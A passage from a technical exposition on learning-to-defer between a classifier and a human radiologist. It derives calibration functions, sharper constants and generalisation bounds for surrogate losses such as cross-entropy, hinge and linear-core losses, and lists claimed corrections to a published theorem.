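At test time the system defers when ρ is above 0.5. Computing the human's log-loss requires a stated probability, not just a decision, and the result can be misleading. A radiologist who is right 90% of the time but always claims 99.9% certainty has an average log-loss of 0.69. A classifier that is right 80% of the time and claims 80% certainty has a lower log-loss, 0.50, even though it errs twice as often.

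Mozannar and Sontag analysed a version for any number of classes that needs only the human's decisions:

L_mix = −(1 − ρ) · log p_y + ρ · 1{m ≠ y}.

Here the softmax covers only the K answers, and ρ has its own pair of scores. For any fixed ρ below 1, the best classifier outputs are p_k = η_k. Substituting them gives (1−ρ) · H + ρ · (1−a), where H = −Σ η_k log η_k is the entropy of the class probabilities. This is linear in ρ, so the best ρ is 1 if H is above 1 − a and 0 if it is below. The ideal rule instead compares 1 − a with the classifier's error probability, 1 − max η_k. For probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, the entropy is 0.50 and the error probability is 0.2. A radiologist who errs 40% of the time would therefore get the case, for a regret of 0.2, and more data would not correct the mistake.

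Since H is never below 1 − max η_k, this flaw can only cause too much deferral. But in the CIFAR-10 experiment, Mozannar and Sontag's implementation of the Madras loss almost never deferred when the expert knew fewer than eight classes. With seven, the team was right on 90.4% of images, compared with 96.5% for L_CE. By their account, the classifier had fitted the training images perfectly, so its training loss went to zero and deferring could not improve on it. This looks more like overfitting than the inconsistency they proved, though they take it as a hint that consistency is crucial. L_CE is less exposed to this problem because, even on a memorised training image, its second term keeps p_⊥ near 1/2 if the human was right.

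The mixture idea returned in a different form in 2023, when Mozannar and colleagues put the sum inside the logarithm:

L_RS = −2 · log(p_y + 1{m = y} · p_⊥),

with the softmax again over all K+1 actions. On the case with p_⊥ = 0.99 and p_y = 0.005, this loss is 0.01 if the radiologist was right, compared with 5.3 for L_CE. The network can leave such cases to the radiologist without also having to learn their answers.

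## The calibration function that converts surrogate regret into deferral regret

Consistency alone gives no rate. A hospital that has brought its surrogate regret down to 0.001 still doesn't know whether its team errs half a percentage point more often than necessary or twenty points more often. The calibration function ψ answers that question. It increases from ψ(0) = 0 and satisfies

ψ(deferral regret) ≤ surrogate regret

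for every population and every set of scores a network might produce. If ψ(t) = t²/4, for example, a surrogate regret of 0.001 limits deferral regret to 2√0.001, or 6.3 percentage points. Both regrets in this section compare a system with the best of all possible functions; restricted model classes need extra terms.

The calibration function comes from ordinary classification. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses*, credit the first bounds of this kind to work on two-class problems by Tong Zhang (2004), Peter Bartlett, Michael Jordan and Jon McAuliffe (2006), and Ingo Steinwart (2007). Steinwart also developed general tools that extend to more classes. Charusaie and colleagues applied the same definition to deferral and derived ψ for Mozannar and Sontag's cross-entropy loss.

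Much of this literature inverts the inequality to bound deferral regret by a function of surrogate regret. A loss with a quadratic ψ is therefore said to have a "square-root rate", and a loss whose ψ is proportional to t a "linear rate". A linear rate is better because halving the guaranteed deferral regret requires only halving the surrogate regret, while a square-root rate requires cutting it to a quarter.

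### The published proof

Write w_i for the average weight on action i at a given x (with 0-1 costs, η_k for answer k and a for deferral) and N_x for the sum of the weights. As in the consistency proof, the surrogate regret at x is N_x times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the normalised weights q_i = w_i/N_x and the network's outputs p,

KL(q‖p) = Σ_i q_i · log(q_i/p_i).

For the example image, with weights 0.8, 0.2 and 0.9, the ideal outputs are 0.421, 0.105 and 0.474. Suppose the network produces 0.45, 0.11 and 0.44. The network then keeps a case that it should defer, for a deferral regret of 0.1. Multiplying the divergence of 0.0023 by N_x, which is 1.9, gives a surrogate regret of 0.0044.

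The proof has to show that a mistake like this cannot come with an even smaller surrogate regret than some ψ(0.1). Let i be the best action and j the one the system takes. The deferral regret at x is N_x · (q_i − q_j), and Charusaie and colleagues split the difference into two parts:

q_i − q_j = (q_i − p_j) + (p_j − q_j).

The first part compares the largest entry of q with the largest entry of p, and the second compares q and p at the chosen action. Both are small if p is close to q. Pinsker's inequality makes this precise:

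Σ_i |p_i − q_i| ≤ √(2·KL(q‖p)).

In the example, the left side is 0.0674 and the right side 0.0680. Charusaie and colleagues apply the inequality to each part separately, so the deferral regret at x is at most 2·N_x·√(2·KL). Squaring this gives

(deferral regret at x)² ≤ 8·N_x · (surrogate regret at x).

They then bound N_x by 2MK, where K is the number of possible answers and M is the largest absolute cost of any action (not the human's decision, for which the same letter stands elsewhere). At a single x, this gives the published function,

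ψ(t) = t²/(16MK).

Jensen's inequality extends the bound from one image to the whole population. A convex function of an average is at most the average of the function, and squaring is convex, so ψ of the average deferral regret is at most the average of ψ over all images. That average is at most the average surrogate regret, because the bound holds for each image.

This last step can make the bound much weaker. Suppose 5% of images are like the example, and the network gets the decision wrong on all of them and makes no other mistakes. The average deferral regret is 0.005. With ψ(t) = t²/4, the surrogate regret on each of those images is at least 0.0025, so the average surrogate regret is at least 0.000125. But applying ψ to the average deferral regret of 0.005 gives only 0.00000625, a bound 20 times weaker. Jensen's inequality is tight only if the regret is spread evenly over all cases,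 which would be an unusual pattern of errors. Assumptions about how many cases are clear-cut can recover some of the lost tightness.

### A sharper constant

With 0-1 costs, the bound does not need the factor K, because N_x is 1 + a, which is at most 2 however many diagnoses the system chooses among. Replacing 2MK with 2 turns the published function into t²/16.

Pinsker's inequality also does more than the proof asks of it. It limits the sum of all the changes in probability, while the proof allows two separate changes of that size. For the system to choose j, p_j must be at least p_i, so

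q_i − q_j ≤ (q_i − p_i) + (p_j − q_j) ≤ Σ |p − q|.

One application is enough. That saves a factor of 2 in the regret and 4 in its square, and the function becomes t²/4.

The same constant also follows from the chain rule for KL divergence. If the best action and the chosen action form one group and all other actions form a second, the chain rule splits KL(q‖p) into three nonnegative terms. The first measures how much q and p differ in the total probability they give each group. The other two measure how much they differ in how that probability is divided within each group, weighted by the probability q gives the group. Keeping only the within-group term for the first group gives a lower bound on KL(q‖p).

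Let w₁ be the weight of the best action and w₂ the weight of the chosen one. Inside the pair, q gives the best action a share of s = w₁/(w₁+w₂), which is at least 1/2. The network chose the other action, so p gives the best action a share of at most 1/2. The divergence is smallest when that share is exactly 1/2. Multiplying by N_x turns the pair's probability under q into w₁ + w₂, and therefore

surrogate regret at x ≥ (w₁+w₂) · KL((s, 1−s) ‖ (½, ½)).

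Pinsker's inequality, applied to these two shares, gives

surrogate regret at x ≥ (w₁ − w₂)² / (2(w₁ + w₂)).

The numerator is the squared deferral regret. Neither weight can exceed 1, so the denominator is at most 4, and

ψ(t) = t²/4.

For the example image, the weights are 0.9 and 0.8. The wrong decision with the smallest surrogate regret occurs when the system outputs 0.447 for both deferral and the first answer, outputs 0.105 for the second answer, and breaks the tie in favor of the classifier. The surrogate regret is then 1.7 times the divergence between the shares (0.529, 0.471) and (½, ½), or about 0.00294. The formula with both weights gives the same number to three digits, and t²/4 gives 0.0025. The published function, with K = 2 and M = 1, gives 0.00031.

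The gap widens with more classes. With K = 10, guaranteeing a deferral regret of at most ε = 0.05 requires a surrogate regret of 0.000625 under the sharper function and 0.0000156 under the published one, which is 40 times smaller. The ratio matters even more when converted into training cases.

No constant larger than 1/4 can work for all small t. If an image has a certain diagnosis and a radiologist gets it right with probability 1 − t, the weights are 1 and 1 − t, and the smallest surrogate regret for a needless deferral approaches t²/4 as t shrinks. At t = 0.05, this regret is 0.00064.

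The chain rule is even more useful when costs are not 0 or 1. If the hospital charges for consultations, every wrong answer gets some weight whenever the radiologist errs, so N_x can grow with K. But the bound involves only the two weights in the pair. If costs lie between 0 and M, each weight is at most M, so ψ(t) = t²/(4M) for any number of classes.

The theorem in Charusaie and colleagues also has a general part, but its printed constant is too favorable. It states that if C·t^e is a calibration function for a loss in ordinary classification, then C·t^e/M^(e−1) is one for the deferral version. Cross-entropy has C = 1/2 and e = 2, so with M = 1 the formula would make t²/2 a calibration function for deferral. A deferral regret of 0.1 would then require a surrogate regret of at least 0.005, but the example image has only 0.00294. The proof bounds N_x by M, although N_x is 1 + a and can reach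 2. Replacing M by 2 corrects the statement for 0-1 costs and gives t²/4 again.

### Why near-ties force a square root

Better constants do not remove the square, whose origin is easier to see in the scores than in the probabilities. With cross-entropy, the ideal lead of the best action's score over the runner-up's is log(w₁/w₂), which is 0.118 for weights of 0.9 and 0.8. If the radiologist's accuracy were 0.81 instead of 0.9, the ideal lead would be 0.0124. The lead shrinks roughly in proportion to the best action's advantage, and losing it is enough to make the network's decision wrong.

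Near its minimum, a smooth surrogate loss rises roughly with the square of the distance from that minimum. Choosing an option that is worse by t therefore adds t to the deferral regret but may add only on the order of t² to the surrogate loss. With an accuracy of 0.81, when the deferral regret falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the smallest possible surrogate regret falls from 0.00294 to 0.000031, a factor of about 95. During training, the surrogate loss can be close to its minimum while many close decisions are still wrong.

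Mao and colleagues prove that this happens for a very broad family of losses. In the two-class case, let Φ(−u) be the loss when the true answer leads by u (for the logistic loss, Φ(u) = log(1 + e^u)). They assume that Φ is convex and twice continuously differentiable, with a positive slope and positive curvature at zero, and that the scores can take any real value. The best possible ψ then lies between two positive multiples of t² for small t. A second-order expansion even gives the leading constant:

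ψ(t) ≈ t² · Φ′(0)² / (2Φ″(0)).

For the logistic loss, the slope at zero has magnitude 1/2 and the curvature is 1/4, so ψ(t) is approximately t²/2 for small t. This approximation is inversely proportional to the curvature, so a loss with the same slope but less curvature at zero has a larger ψ near zero.

The multiclass theorem of Mao and colleagues covers losses that apply a function to the softmax output of the true class, if that function is strictly decreasing and has positive curvature between 0 and 1/2. Cross-entropy and generalised cross-entropy qualify. The result carries over to deferral because, at each x, the deferral loss is N_x times an ordinary classification loss with class probabilities q. Earlier work had shown only that smooth two-class losses can do no better than a square-root rate. Mao and colleagues also prove that these losses achieve that rate.

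Rafael Frongillo and Bo Waggoner showed in 2021 that piecewise-linear convex losses avoid the square-root rate. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) describes a dichotomy, with linear rates for piecewise-linear losses and square-root rates for smooth ones. The best-known piecewise-linear example is the hinge loss from support vector machines, which falls in a straight line until the true answer leads by a fixed margin and is zero afterwards. Its lowest point is at a corner, and moving away from a corner raises the loss in proportion to the distance.

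### Other surrogates for deferral

The same pointwise reasoning gives calibration functions for other ways of training a deferral system.

A one-vs-all loss gives each answer its own yes-or-no output and adds another for whether the human is right. The ideal outputs are then η_1, …, η_K and a. If the logistic loss trains each of them, the surrogate regret is a sum of K+1 separate binary KL divergences. To choose the wrong action, the network has to bring two outputs together, for instance by moving 0.9 down to 0.85 and 0.8 up to 0.85. If the ideal outputs are t apart, Pinsker's inequality shows that each move adds at least 2(t/2)² to the surrogate regret, for a total of at least t². For the example image, this bound is 0.01 and the exact minimum is 0.0199.

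For generalised cross-entropy with parameter τ and n classes, Mao and colleagues quote a bound equivalent to ψ(t) = t²/(2n^(τ−1)). Deferral has K+1 actions and an N_x of up to 2, so the function becomes t²/(4(K+1)^(τ−1)). Here the function does depend on the number of classes, and more strongly as τ approaches 2.

At τ = 2, the loss becomes mean absolute error, 1 − p_y, and the rate becomes linear. The surrogate regret at x is Σ_k p_k · (w_max − w_k), where w_max is the largest weight. The chosen action has the largest output, which is at least 1/(K+1), so a wrong choice with deferral regret t has surrogate regret of at least t/(K+1). Although the loss is a smooth function of the scores, Mao and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply because 1 − p_y has no curvature as a function of p_y. However, the loss is not convex in the scores, and its gradient is close to zero where the network's predictions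 are worst. If all 11 outputs are equal at the start of training, the gradient on the true answer's score is 0.08, compared with 0.91 for ordinary cross-entropy.

Liu, Regol and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification*, study a router that sends each case to one of T classifiers and learns all of them together. They prove a linear bound on the excess cost, which is at most T(K−1) times the excess hinge loss. Their setting differs from deferral to a human, such as a radiologist, who is not trained along with the program.

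A similar bound does hold for a fixed human. Treat deferral as an extra class, require the K+1 scores to add up to zero, and use the multiclass hinge loss that sums max(0, g_k + 1/K) over every action k except the target. At x, the average loss is

Σ_k (N_x − w_k) · max(0, g_k + 1/K).

The best policy puts all the positive terms on the action with the largest weight. If a system chooses another action k, its score g_k must be at least zero, because it is the largest score and the scores average zero. The term max(0, g_k + 1/K) is at least 1/K, and each unit of it adds t more to the expected surrogate loss than it would on the best action, so the surrogate regret is at least t/K.

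The table gives the functions for 0-1 costs. Its last two columns show the surrogate regret that guarantees a deferral regret of 0.05 or 0.005 when K = 10.

| Surrogate | ψ(t) | For 0.05 | For 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, published function | t²/(16K) | 0.0000156 | 0.000000156 |
| Cross-entropy, sharper function | t²/4 | 0.000625 | 0.00000625 |
| One-vs-all logistic | t² | 0.0025 | 0.000025 |
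| Generalised cross-entropy, τ = 1.5 | t²/(4√(K+1)) | 0.000188 | 0.00000188 |
| Mean absolute error | t/(K+1) | 0.0045 | 0.00045 |
| Hinge, fixed human | t/K | 0.0050 | 0.00050 |
| Hinge, two learned classifiers | t/(2(K−1)) | 0.0028 | 0.00028 |

The power of t is a better basis for comparing the losses than the constant. Multiplying a loss by ten multiplies its ψ by ten but changes nothing about training except the step size. The one-vs-all loss is a sum of K+1 separate losses, so its larger constant partly reflects a larger loss, which also has more random error. The hinge loss and cross-entropy have different powers of t, so the hinge loss can have 8 times as much surrogate regret as cross-entropy and still meet a target of 0.05, and 80 times as much at a target of 0.005.

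Some theoretical results assume the better rate. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* studies cases that arrive one at a time, with feedback only on the action the system takes, and bounds total deferral regret over T cases by a multiple of T^(2/3). The proof assumes a surrogate with linear calibration, but cross-entropy, the usual choice for deferral, doesn't have this property.

For convex losses with corners, standard gradient methods guarantee an optimisation error that shrinks like 1/√T after T steps, compared with 1/T for smooth convex losses. These guarantees don't extend to neural networks, whose training problem is not convex, but the slower convergence with corners is one reason to want a loss that has a linear rate and no corners.

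### Linear-core losses

Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Linear-Core Surrogates*, construct such a loss for two-class problems. Let u be the true answer's lead, so that u = 0 is a tie. For u between −1 and 1, the loss is linear, equal to a constant minus u. Outside that interval, it is a shifted and rescaled smooth loss, such as the logistic, that matches the linear part's value and slope where they join.

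Suppose the two answers have probabilities 0.55 and 0.45. With the logistic loss, the more probable answer's ideal lead is 0.20, and losing that lead raises the average loss by 0.005. With the logistic version of the linear core, the ideal lead is 1.20, because the average loss keeps falling at a constant rate until the core ends. The classifier gets the decision wrong only if this lead falls back through the core to zero, which raises the average loss by 0.110. Mohri and Zhong prove that this increase is always at least t, so ψ(t) = t. This doesn't contradict the square-root theorem, which requires positive curvature at zero, because the linear core is designed to have zero curvature there.

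The rates were checked by exact calculation for a biased coin whose probability of heads differed from one half by between 0.0001 and 0.1. On logarithmic axes, the plot of classification regret against surrogate regret had slope 1 for the linear-core loss and slope 1/2 for the logistic loss.

One drawback is that the rate depends on the width of the core. If the core runs from −b to b, the guarantee becomes ψ(t) = b·t, which is weak when b is small. With b = 0.00001, the coin calculation gave the same curve as the logistic loss. Another drawback is that an answer's ideal lead jumps from −1 to 1 as its probability passes one half, which a network with continuous outputs cannot follow exactly. The harm is limited because the average loss is almost flat across the core near a tie, but scores inside the core give little information about the underlying probabilities. With logistic tails, the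 loss is also only once differentiable, because its curvature jumps where the core meets the tails.

Deferral needs more than two actions. Mohri and Zhong extend the construction to any number of classes by applying the two-class loss to the true answer's lead over each other answer and summing the results, and they state the same linear bound, ψ(t) = t. Their proof assumes that one set of scores can give every pair of classes its ideal lead, but with logistic tails this fails for three actions. The ideal lead of an action with weight w₁ over one with weight w₂ is 1 + log(w₁/w₂). For three actions in descending order of weight, the ideal leads of the first over the second and the second over the third add up to 2 + log(w₁/w₃), but the ideal lead of the first over the third is 1 + log(w₁/w₃), so no scores can satisfy all three.

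For the example image, with weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, the scores that minimize the surrogate risk give deferral a lead of 0.75 over the first answer, which is inside the core. Removing that lead produces a surrogate regret of 0.044 and a deferral regret of 0.1, but the stated bound requires a surrogate regret of at least 0.1. A smaller constant would not restore the linear rate. If the radiologist's accuracy drops to 0.81, the deferral regret falls to 0.01 and the surrogate regret to 0.00045, so a tenth of the deferral regret corresponds to about a hundredth of the surrogate regret. The core removes the curvature between the top two actions, but their leads over the third action reintroduce it. Dividing the weights by their sum gives a counterexample for ordinary three-class problems too.

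Deferral always involves at least two answers and the human, so the multiclass linear-core loss has a square-root rate in this setting, like cross-entropy. It may still be a good loss for other reasons. In a CIFAR-10 experiment with no human to defer to and 30% of the labels corrupted, mostly on ambiguous images, Mohri and Zhong report 80.5% accuracy for a variant that smooths only one side, compared with 77.8% for cross-entropy.

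The two-class result does cover deferral when the hospital trains its classifier first and then holds it fixed, because the rejector can then only keep each image or defer it. Let v be the probability that the fixed classifier is right. Applying the linear-core loss to the rejector's score, with average weights v for keeping and a for deferring, gives a surrogate regret of at least |v − a| for each wrong decision. The rate is linear, but regret is measured against the best rejector for that classifier, so any loss from training the classifier and rejector separately remains.

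For joint training, the convolutional Fenchel–Young losses that Yuzhou Cao and colleagues introduced in 2025 may be more promising. They are smooth and convex, have linear rates, and build the target loss into the surrogate. Mohri and Zhong object that, with more than two classes, each gradient step requires solving a separate optimisation problem, and that turning scores into decisions takes more than picking the highest score.

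## The generalisation bound for cross-entropy deferral

A network trained on L_CE has a low average loss on the hospital's past cases. Charusaie and colleagues proved a theorem that converts this into a limit on deferral regret. It assumes n complete triples (x, y, m) and K+1 score functions from one class F, with values that always lie between −C and C. It also assumes that training finds the lowest training loss the class allows. In outline, with probability at least 1−δ,

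ψ(deferral regret) ≤ complexity term + confidence term + approximation error.

Deferral regret here compares the trained system with the best possible rule, even if that rule is outside the class. The right-hand side is a bound on surrogate regret. The published formula for this bound contains several slips, and deriving each term makes them easier to spot.

### From training loss to surrogate regret

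Let S(f) be the average of L_CE over the population when the network's scores are f, and let Ŝ(f) be its average over the n training cases. Within the class of scores, let f̂ minimise Ŝ and f° minimise S.

For scores fixed in advance, Ŝ is an average of n independent losses and will be close to S. But training picks f̂ because it does well on these particular cases, so Ŝ(f̂) is probably too optimistic. As for the benchmark, the proof therefore bounds the gap between S and Ŝ for every f in the class at once, a step known as uniform convergence. If the loss on a case always lies between 0 and B, the standard theorem gives, with probability at least 1−δ/2,

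S(f) ≤ Ŝ(f) + 2R_n(L_CE) + B·√(log(2/δ)/(2n)) for every f,

where R_n(L_CE) is the Rademacher complexity of the losses that the class can produce.

The rest is a short chain. Ŝ(f̂) is at most Ŝ(f°), because f̂ has the lowest training loss. Since f° does not depend on the training cases, Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded independent quantities strays from its mean, gives Ŝ(f°) ≤ S(f°) + B·√(log(2/δ)/(2n)), again with probability at least 1−δ/2. Finally, S(f°) exceeds the lowest loss of any function by the approximation error. Together,

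surrogate regret ≤ 2R_n(L_CE) + B·√(2·log(2/δ)/n) + approximation error.

The complexity term measures how well the class can fit accidental patterns in n cases. The confidence term accounts for the risk of an unrepresentative sample. Both shrink as the hospital collects more cases, usually like 1/√n, but the approximation error does not.

The proof also includes an optimisation error, the amount by which the network's training loss exceeds the lowest achievable. This term is absent from the theorem only because the theorem assumes perfect training. A real neural network will have some optimisation error, and reducing it takes a better optimiser or longer training rather than more patients.

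### The largest possible loss

An output p_i is smallest when its own score is −C and every other score is C. Then

−log p_i = log(1 + K·e^(2C)) ≤ 2C + log(K+1).

L_CE adds up at most two such terms, one for the true answer and one for deferral, so

B = 4C + 2·log(K+1).

For a pneumonia system with K = 2 and C = 1, B is 6.2. The true maximum is 4.5, because the two outputs cannot both be at their minimum, but the simpler formula still gives a valid upper bound.

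A larger C allows more extreme outputs, which can lower the approximation error, but it also raises B and usually the complexity of F. With C = 1, one output can be at most e² (about 7.4) times another. That is enough for the example image, whose ideal outputs are 0.421, 0.105 and 0.474, but not for an image on which one diagnosis is nearly certain.

### The complexity of K+1 scores

The logarithm of a softmax output is

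log p_i = g_i − log Σ_j exp(g_j).

The second part, known as log-sum-exp, mixes all K+1 scores. Charusaie and colleagues show that its complexity is at most the sum of the complexities of the separate scores. For two scores, they rewrite it as

log(e^(g₁) + e^(g₂)) = (g₁ + g₂)/2 + Φ(g₁ − g₂), with Φ(u) = log(e^(u/2) + e^(−u/2)).

The average of the two scores contributes half of each score's complexity. Because the slope of Φ never exceeds 1/2 in size, the classical contraction inequality implies that the complexity of Φ(g₁ − g₂) is at most half that of g₁ − g₂. Φ therefore contributes at most the other half of each score's complexity. Adding one score at a time extends the argument to K+1 scores.

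Leaving some training cases out of the sum Σ σ_i f(x_i), while still dividing by n, cannot raise its average maximum, because the random signs on the omitted cases average to zero for every f. This applies to the deferral part of L_CE, which is active only on cases the radiologist got right. It also applies to the true answer's score, which comes from a different function for each diagnosis. Splitting the cases by diagnosis gives K sums, each with complexity at most R_n(F) by the same argument.

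| Part of L_CE | Complexity, at most |
|---|---|
| Score of the true answer | K·R_n(F) |
| Log-sum-exp for the true answer | (K+1)·R_n(F) |
| Deferral score, where the radiologist was right | R_n(F) |
| Log-sum-exp for deferral, where the radiologist was right | (K+1)·R_n(F) |

The total is

R_n(L_CE) ≤ 3(K+1)·R_n(F).

Because the complexity term has a factor of K+1 and shrinks like 1/√n, going from 2 possible answers to 10 multiplies the number of cases needed to keep that term the same size by (11/3)², or about 13.

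Much of that increase comes from the method of proof. In *ℓ∞ Vector Contraction for Rademacher Complexity*, Foster and Rakhlin (2019) proved a bound that grows like √K, up to logarithmic factors, for any loss that changes by at most a constant multiple of the largest change in any score. L_CE meets this condition with a constant of 4. With their bound, going from 2 answers to 10 would multiply the number of cases needed by roughly 4 instead of 13.

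*A vector-contraction inequality for Rademacher complexities* (Maurer, 2016) gives another way to derive the bound. Its inequality measures changes in the scores by Euclidean length, for which L_CE has a Lipschitz constant of √6. If each score function can be chosen separately, the result is about 3.5(K+1)·R_n(F), slightly worse than the count above. The inequality helps when the score functions are constrained jointly. For example, for linear scores with a limit on the sum of all squared weights, it gives a bound that grows like √(K+1), without extra logarithmic factors.

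### Correcting the published theorem

With p for the human's overall error rate, Charusaie and colleagues print the bound as

ψ(deferral regret) ≤ 2(K+1)·R_n(F) + 2(K+2)·min{p, R_{np/2}(F)} + C·p·(K+2)·exp(−np²/2) + √((8C − 4·log(K+1))·log(2/δ)/n) + approximation error.

Checking this against the proof turns up five slips.

| Quantity | As printed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Largest loss on one case, B | 4C − 2·log(K+1) | 4C + 2·log(K+1) |
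| Confidence term | √(2B·log(2/δ)/n) | B·√(2·log(2/δ)/n) |
| Cases in the deferral terms | Those the human got wrong | Those the human got right |
| Factor on R_n(F) for the true answer's part | K+1 | 2K+1 |
| First entry in the minimum | p | C·(1−p) |

The first is a sign error in the last step of a calculation. In an untrained network with K = 2 and all three scores at zero, every output is 1/3, and the loss on a case the radiologist got right is 2·log 3, or 2.20, which exceeds the printed maximum of 1.80 for C = 1. With K = 10 and C = 1, the printed maximum is negative, so the confidence term becomes the square root of a negative number.

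Rescaling the loss shows that B belongs in front of the square root. Multiplying the loss by 100 multiplies every surrogate regret by 100, so a valid confidence term must also grow by a factor of 100, but with B under the root it would grow only tenfold. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* later gives a learning bound for a family of losses that includes L_CE, and correctly puts the loss range in front of the root.

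The third error starts in a lemma that writes the deferral part of the loss with 1{m ≠ y} instead of 1{m = y}. As a result, the printed deferral terms are zero for a radiologist who is always right, even though the loss then includes −log p_⊥ on every training case, and positive for one who is always wrong, even though the loss then never includes it. The terms should therefore involve P(M = Y), which is 1 − p.

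The last two slips are smaller. First, one lemma proves a factor of 2K+1 for the true answer's part of the loss, but the next lemma uses K+1. Second, the minimum should contain C·(1−p), because functions with values up to C can have complexity up to C, not 1.

With the count from the previous table, the minimum and the exponential are unnecessary, and a corrected bound is

ψ(deferral regret) ≤ 6(K+1)·R_n(F) + (4C + 2·log(K+1))·√(2·log(2/δ)/n) + approximation error.

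For 0-1 costs, ψ(t) = t²/4 can replace the published t²/(16MK), and the human's accuracy no longer appears. Keeping it would help only when the human is often wrong, because the deferral part is then active in fewer cases.

The corrections change the constants in the bound. With K = 2, C = 1 and δ = 0.05, the confidence term rises from 3.6/√n to 16.8/√n. The rate in n stays the same, since all the statistical terms still shrink like 1/√n for the usual classes.

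The slips appear not to have been corrected. The conference page for the paper by Charusaie and colleagues lists no erratum, and the preprint is still the version from July 2022. Charusaie's doctoral thesis, *How Humans Affect Machine Learning* (2025), also analyses the sample complexity of deferral and may contain a corrected statement.

### How many cases the bound requires

Suppose the class contains the ideal function, so the approximation error is zero, and write the remaining terms as c/√n. Deferral regret is at most ε if the surrogate regret is at most ψ(ε) = ε²/4. Setting c/√n = ε²/4 and solving for n gives

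n = 16c²/ε⁴.

For a benchmark method whose deferral regret itself falls as c/√n, the same calculation gives n = c²/ε². The surrogate has a fourth power because ε is squared twice, once in the calibration function and once because statistical error falls with the square root of the number of cases.

For the pneumonia system with K = 2, C = 1 and δ = 0.05, c is about 35 if each score is a weighted sum of image measurements and the vectors of weights and measurements each have length at most 1. R_n(F) is then at most 1/√n, so the complexity term is at most 18/√n. The confidence term is 16.8/√n, and the two add up to about 35/√n.

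| Tolerance ε | Surrogate regret needed | Cases for the surrogate, c = 1 | Cases for the surrogate, c = 35 | Cases at the benchmark rate, c = 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0025 | 160,000 | 196 million | 122,500 |
| 0.05 | 0.000625 | 2.56 million | 3.14 billion | 490,000 |
| Effect of halving ε | a quarter as much | 16 times as many | 16 times as many | 4 times as many |

The benchmark column uses the same c only to isolate the effect of the rate. At equal c, the surrogate needs 16/ε² times as many cases, or 1,600 times at ε = 0.1 and 6,400 times at ε = 0.05.

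The constant in ψ also matters a great deal, because n depends on its square. With the published calibration function, the surrogate would need 64 times as many cases for K = 2. For K = 10, it would need 1,600 times as many, because the published function requires a surrogate regret 40 times smaller than t²/4 does.

The bound on deferral regret falls to 0.1 at 196 million cases, but no hospital has that many chest X-rays with a radiologist's decision recorded for each. With 10,000 cases, the bound is 2√(35/100), or about 1.18. This is uninformative because regret is a difference between two error rates and can't exceed 1. The bound drops below 1 at about 19,600 cases.

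The proof in *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* gives the same conversion. It shows that, at each x, cross-entropy with one expert has deferral regret of at most 2√(surrogate regret), which follows from inverting ψ(t) = t²/4. The paper's final statement has 2√2 in place of 2 because it replaces the same normalising quantity with its largest value in one place and its smallest in another. The larger constant alone would quadruple the number of cases needed.

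*Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) proves a bound with the factor 2 for a different deferral loss, with a correction on each side for restricted model classes. If the corrections are zero and the statistical error is c/√n, the formula 16c²/ε⁴ also applies to that loss, though c may differ. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) also starts from a consistency bound, then adds Rademacher complexity to get a finite-sample guarantee.

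### Why fewer cases may be enough

The calculation shows that 16c²/ε⁴ cases are sufficient under the theorem's assumptions, but not that they are necessary. Proving necessity would require a population on which training with L_CE fails with fewer cases, and Charusaie and colleagues do not construct one.

A population would need 1/ε⁴ cases only if both steps of the argument were tight at once, and there is good reason to doubt that they are. The calibration function is tight when the regret is spread evenly over cases and the network's outputs have moved just far enough to flip each decision. The uniform convergence bound, with its 1/√n rate, must hold for even the worst function in the class, including functions whose loss is so high that training would never choose them.

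A simple example shows how large the gap can be. Suppose that for every X-ray, as for the example image, the two classes have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 and the radiologist is right with probability 0.9. Training then only has to find three output values. The training loss is lowest when these are proportional to the observed frequencies of the two diagnoses and of the radiologist being right, by the same argument that gave the ideal outputs.

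The system makes the wrong choice, which has a regret of 0.1, only if some diagnosis occurs in the training data at least as often as the radiologist is right. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of this by exp(−n·0.1²/2) for the more common diagnosis, and the probability is negligible for the other. With 600 cases, the bound on the total probability is just under 5%. If the gap between the best action and the runner-up is t, the number of cases needed grows like 1/t², the same rate as the benchmark, even though the system trains on cross-entropy.

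The general bound does not capture this because it assumes that surrogate regret falls like 1/√n, while in the example it falls like 1/n. The conversion takes the square root of surrogate regret, so deferral regret in the example falls like 1/√n, and the sample size needed to reach a deferral regret of ε grows like 1/ε² instead of 1/ε⁴.

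## Conditions under which fewer examples suffice

The 1/ε⁴ rate of Charusaie and colleagues comes from squaring 1/ε twice, and two conditions can improve the rate by each removing one squaring. A margin, which depends on the patients and the radiologist, removes the squaring in the calibration function. Fast estimation, which depends on the model class and the loss, removes the squaring due to statistical error.

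### A margin between the best two actions

Call the margin of a case the difference between the two largest of the numbers η_1(x), …, η_K(x) and a(x). Suppose it is at least γ on every case. A wrong decision then has a deferral regret r of at least γ, so r² is at least γr. The surrogate regret at x is at least r²/4 and hence at least γr/4, which also holds for correct decisions because r is then zero. Averaging over cases gives

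deferral regret ≤ 4·(surrogate regret)/γ.

The margin bound has no square root, and averaging does not loosen it because both sides are linear. With γ = 0.2, guaranteeing a deferral regret of ε = 0.05 requires a surrogate regret of at most 0.0025, compared with 0.000625 under the general bound. The margin helps only if γ is larger than ε, since otherwise the general bound is stronger.

The simulated radiologist who is perfect on images with a support device and right 70% of the time on the rest provides such a margin. If the classifier's best answer always has probability 0.8, the margin is 0.2 on images with a device and 0.1 on the others, so γ is 0.1. The condition holds because a yes-or-no feature separates the two groups. If the radiologist's advantage changed gradually from positive to negative across images, some images would be close to a tie. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Optimal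 Learning Under Tsybakov Noise*, likewise object that a fixed margin, known as Massart's condition, excludes many natural populations in logistic regression.

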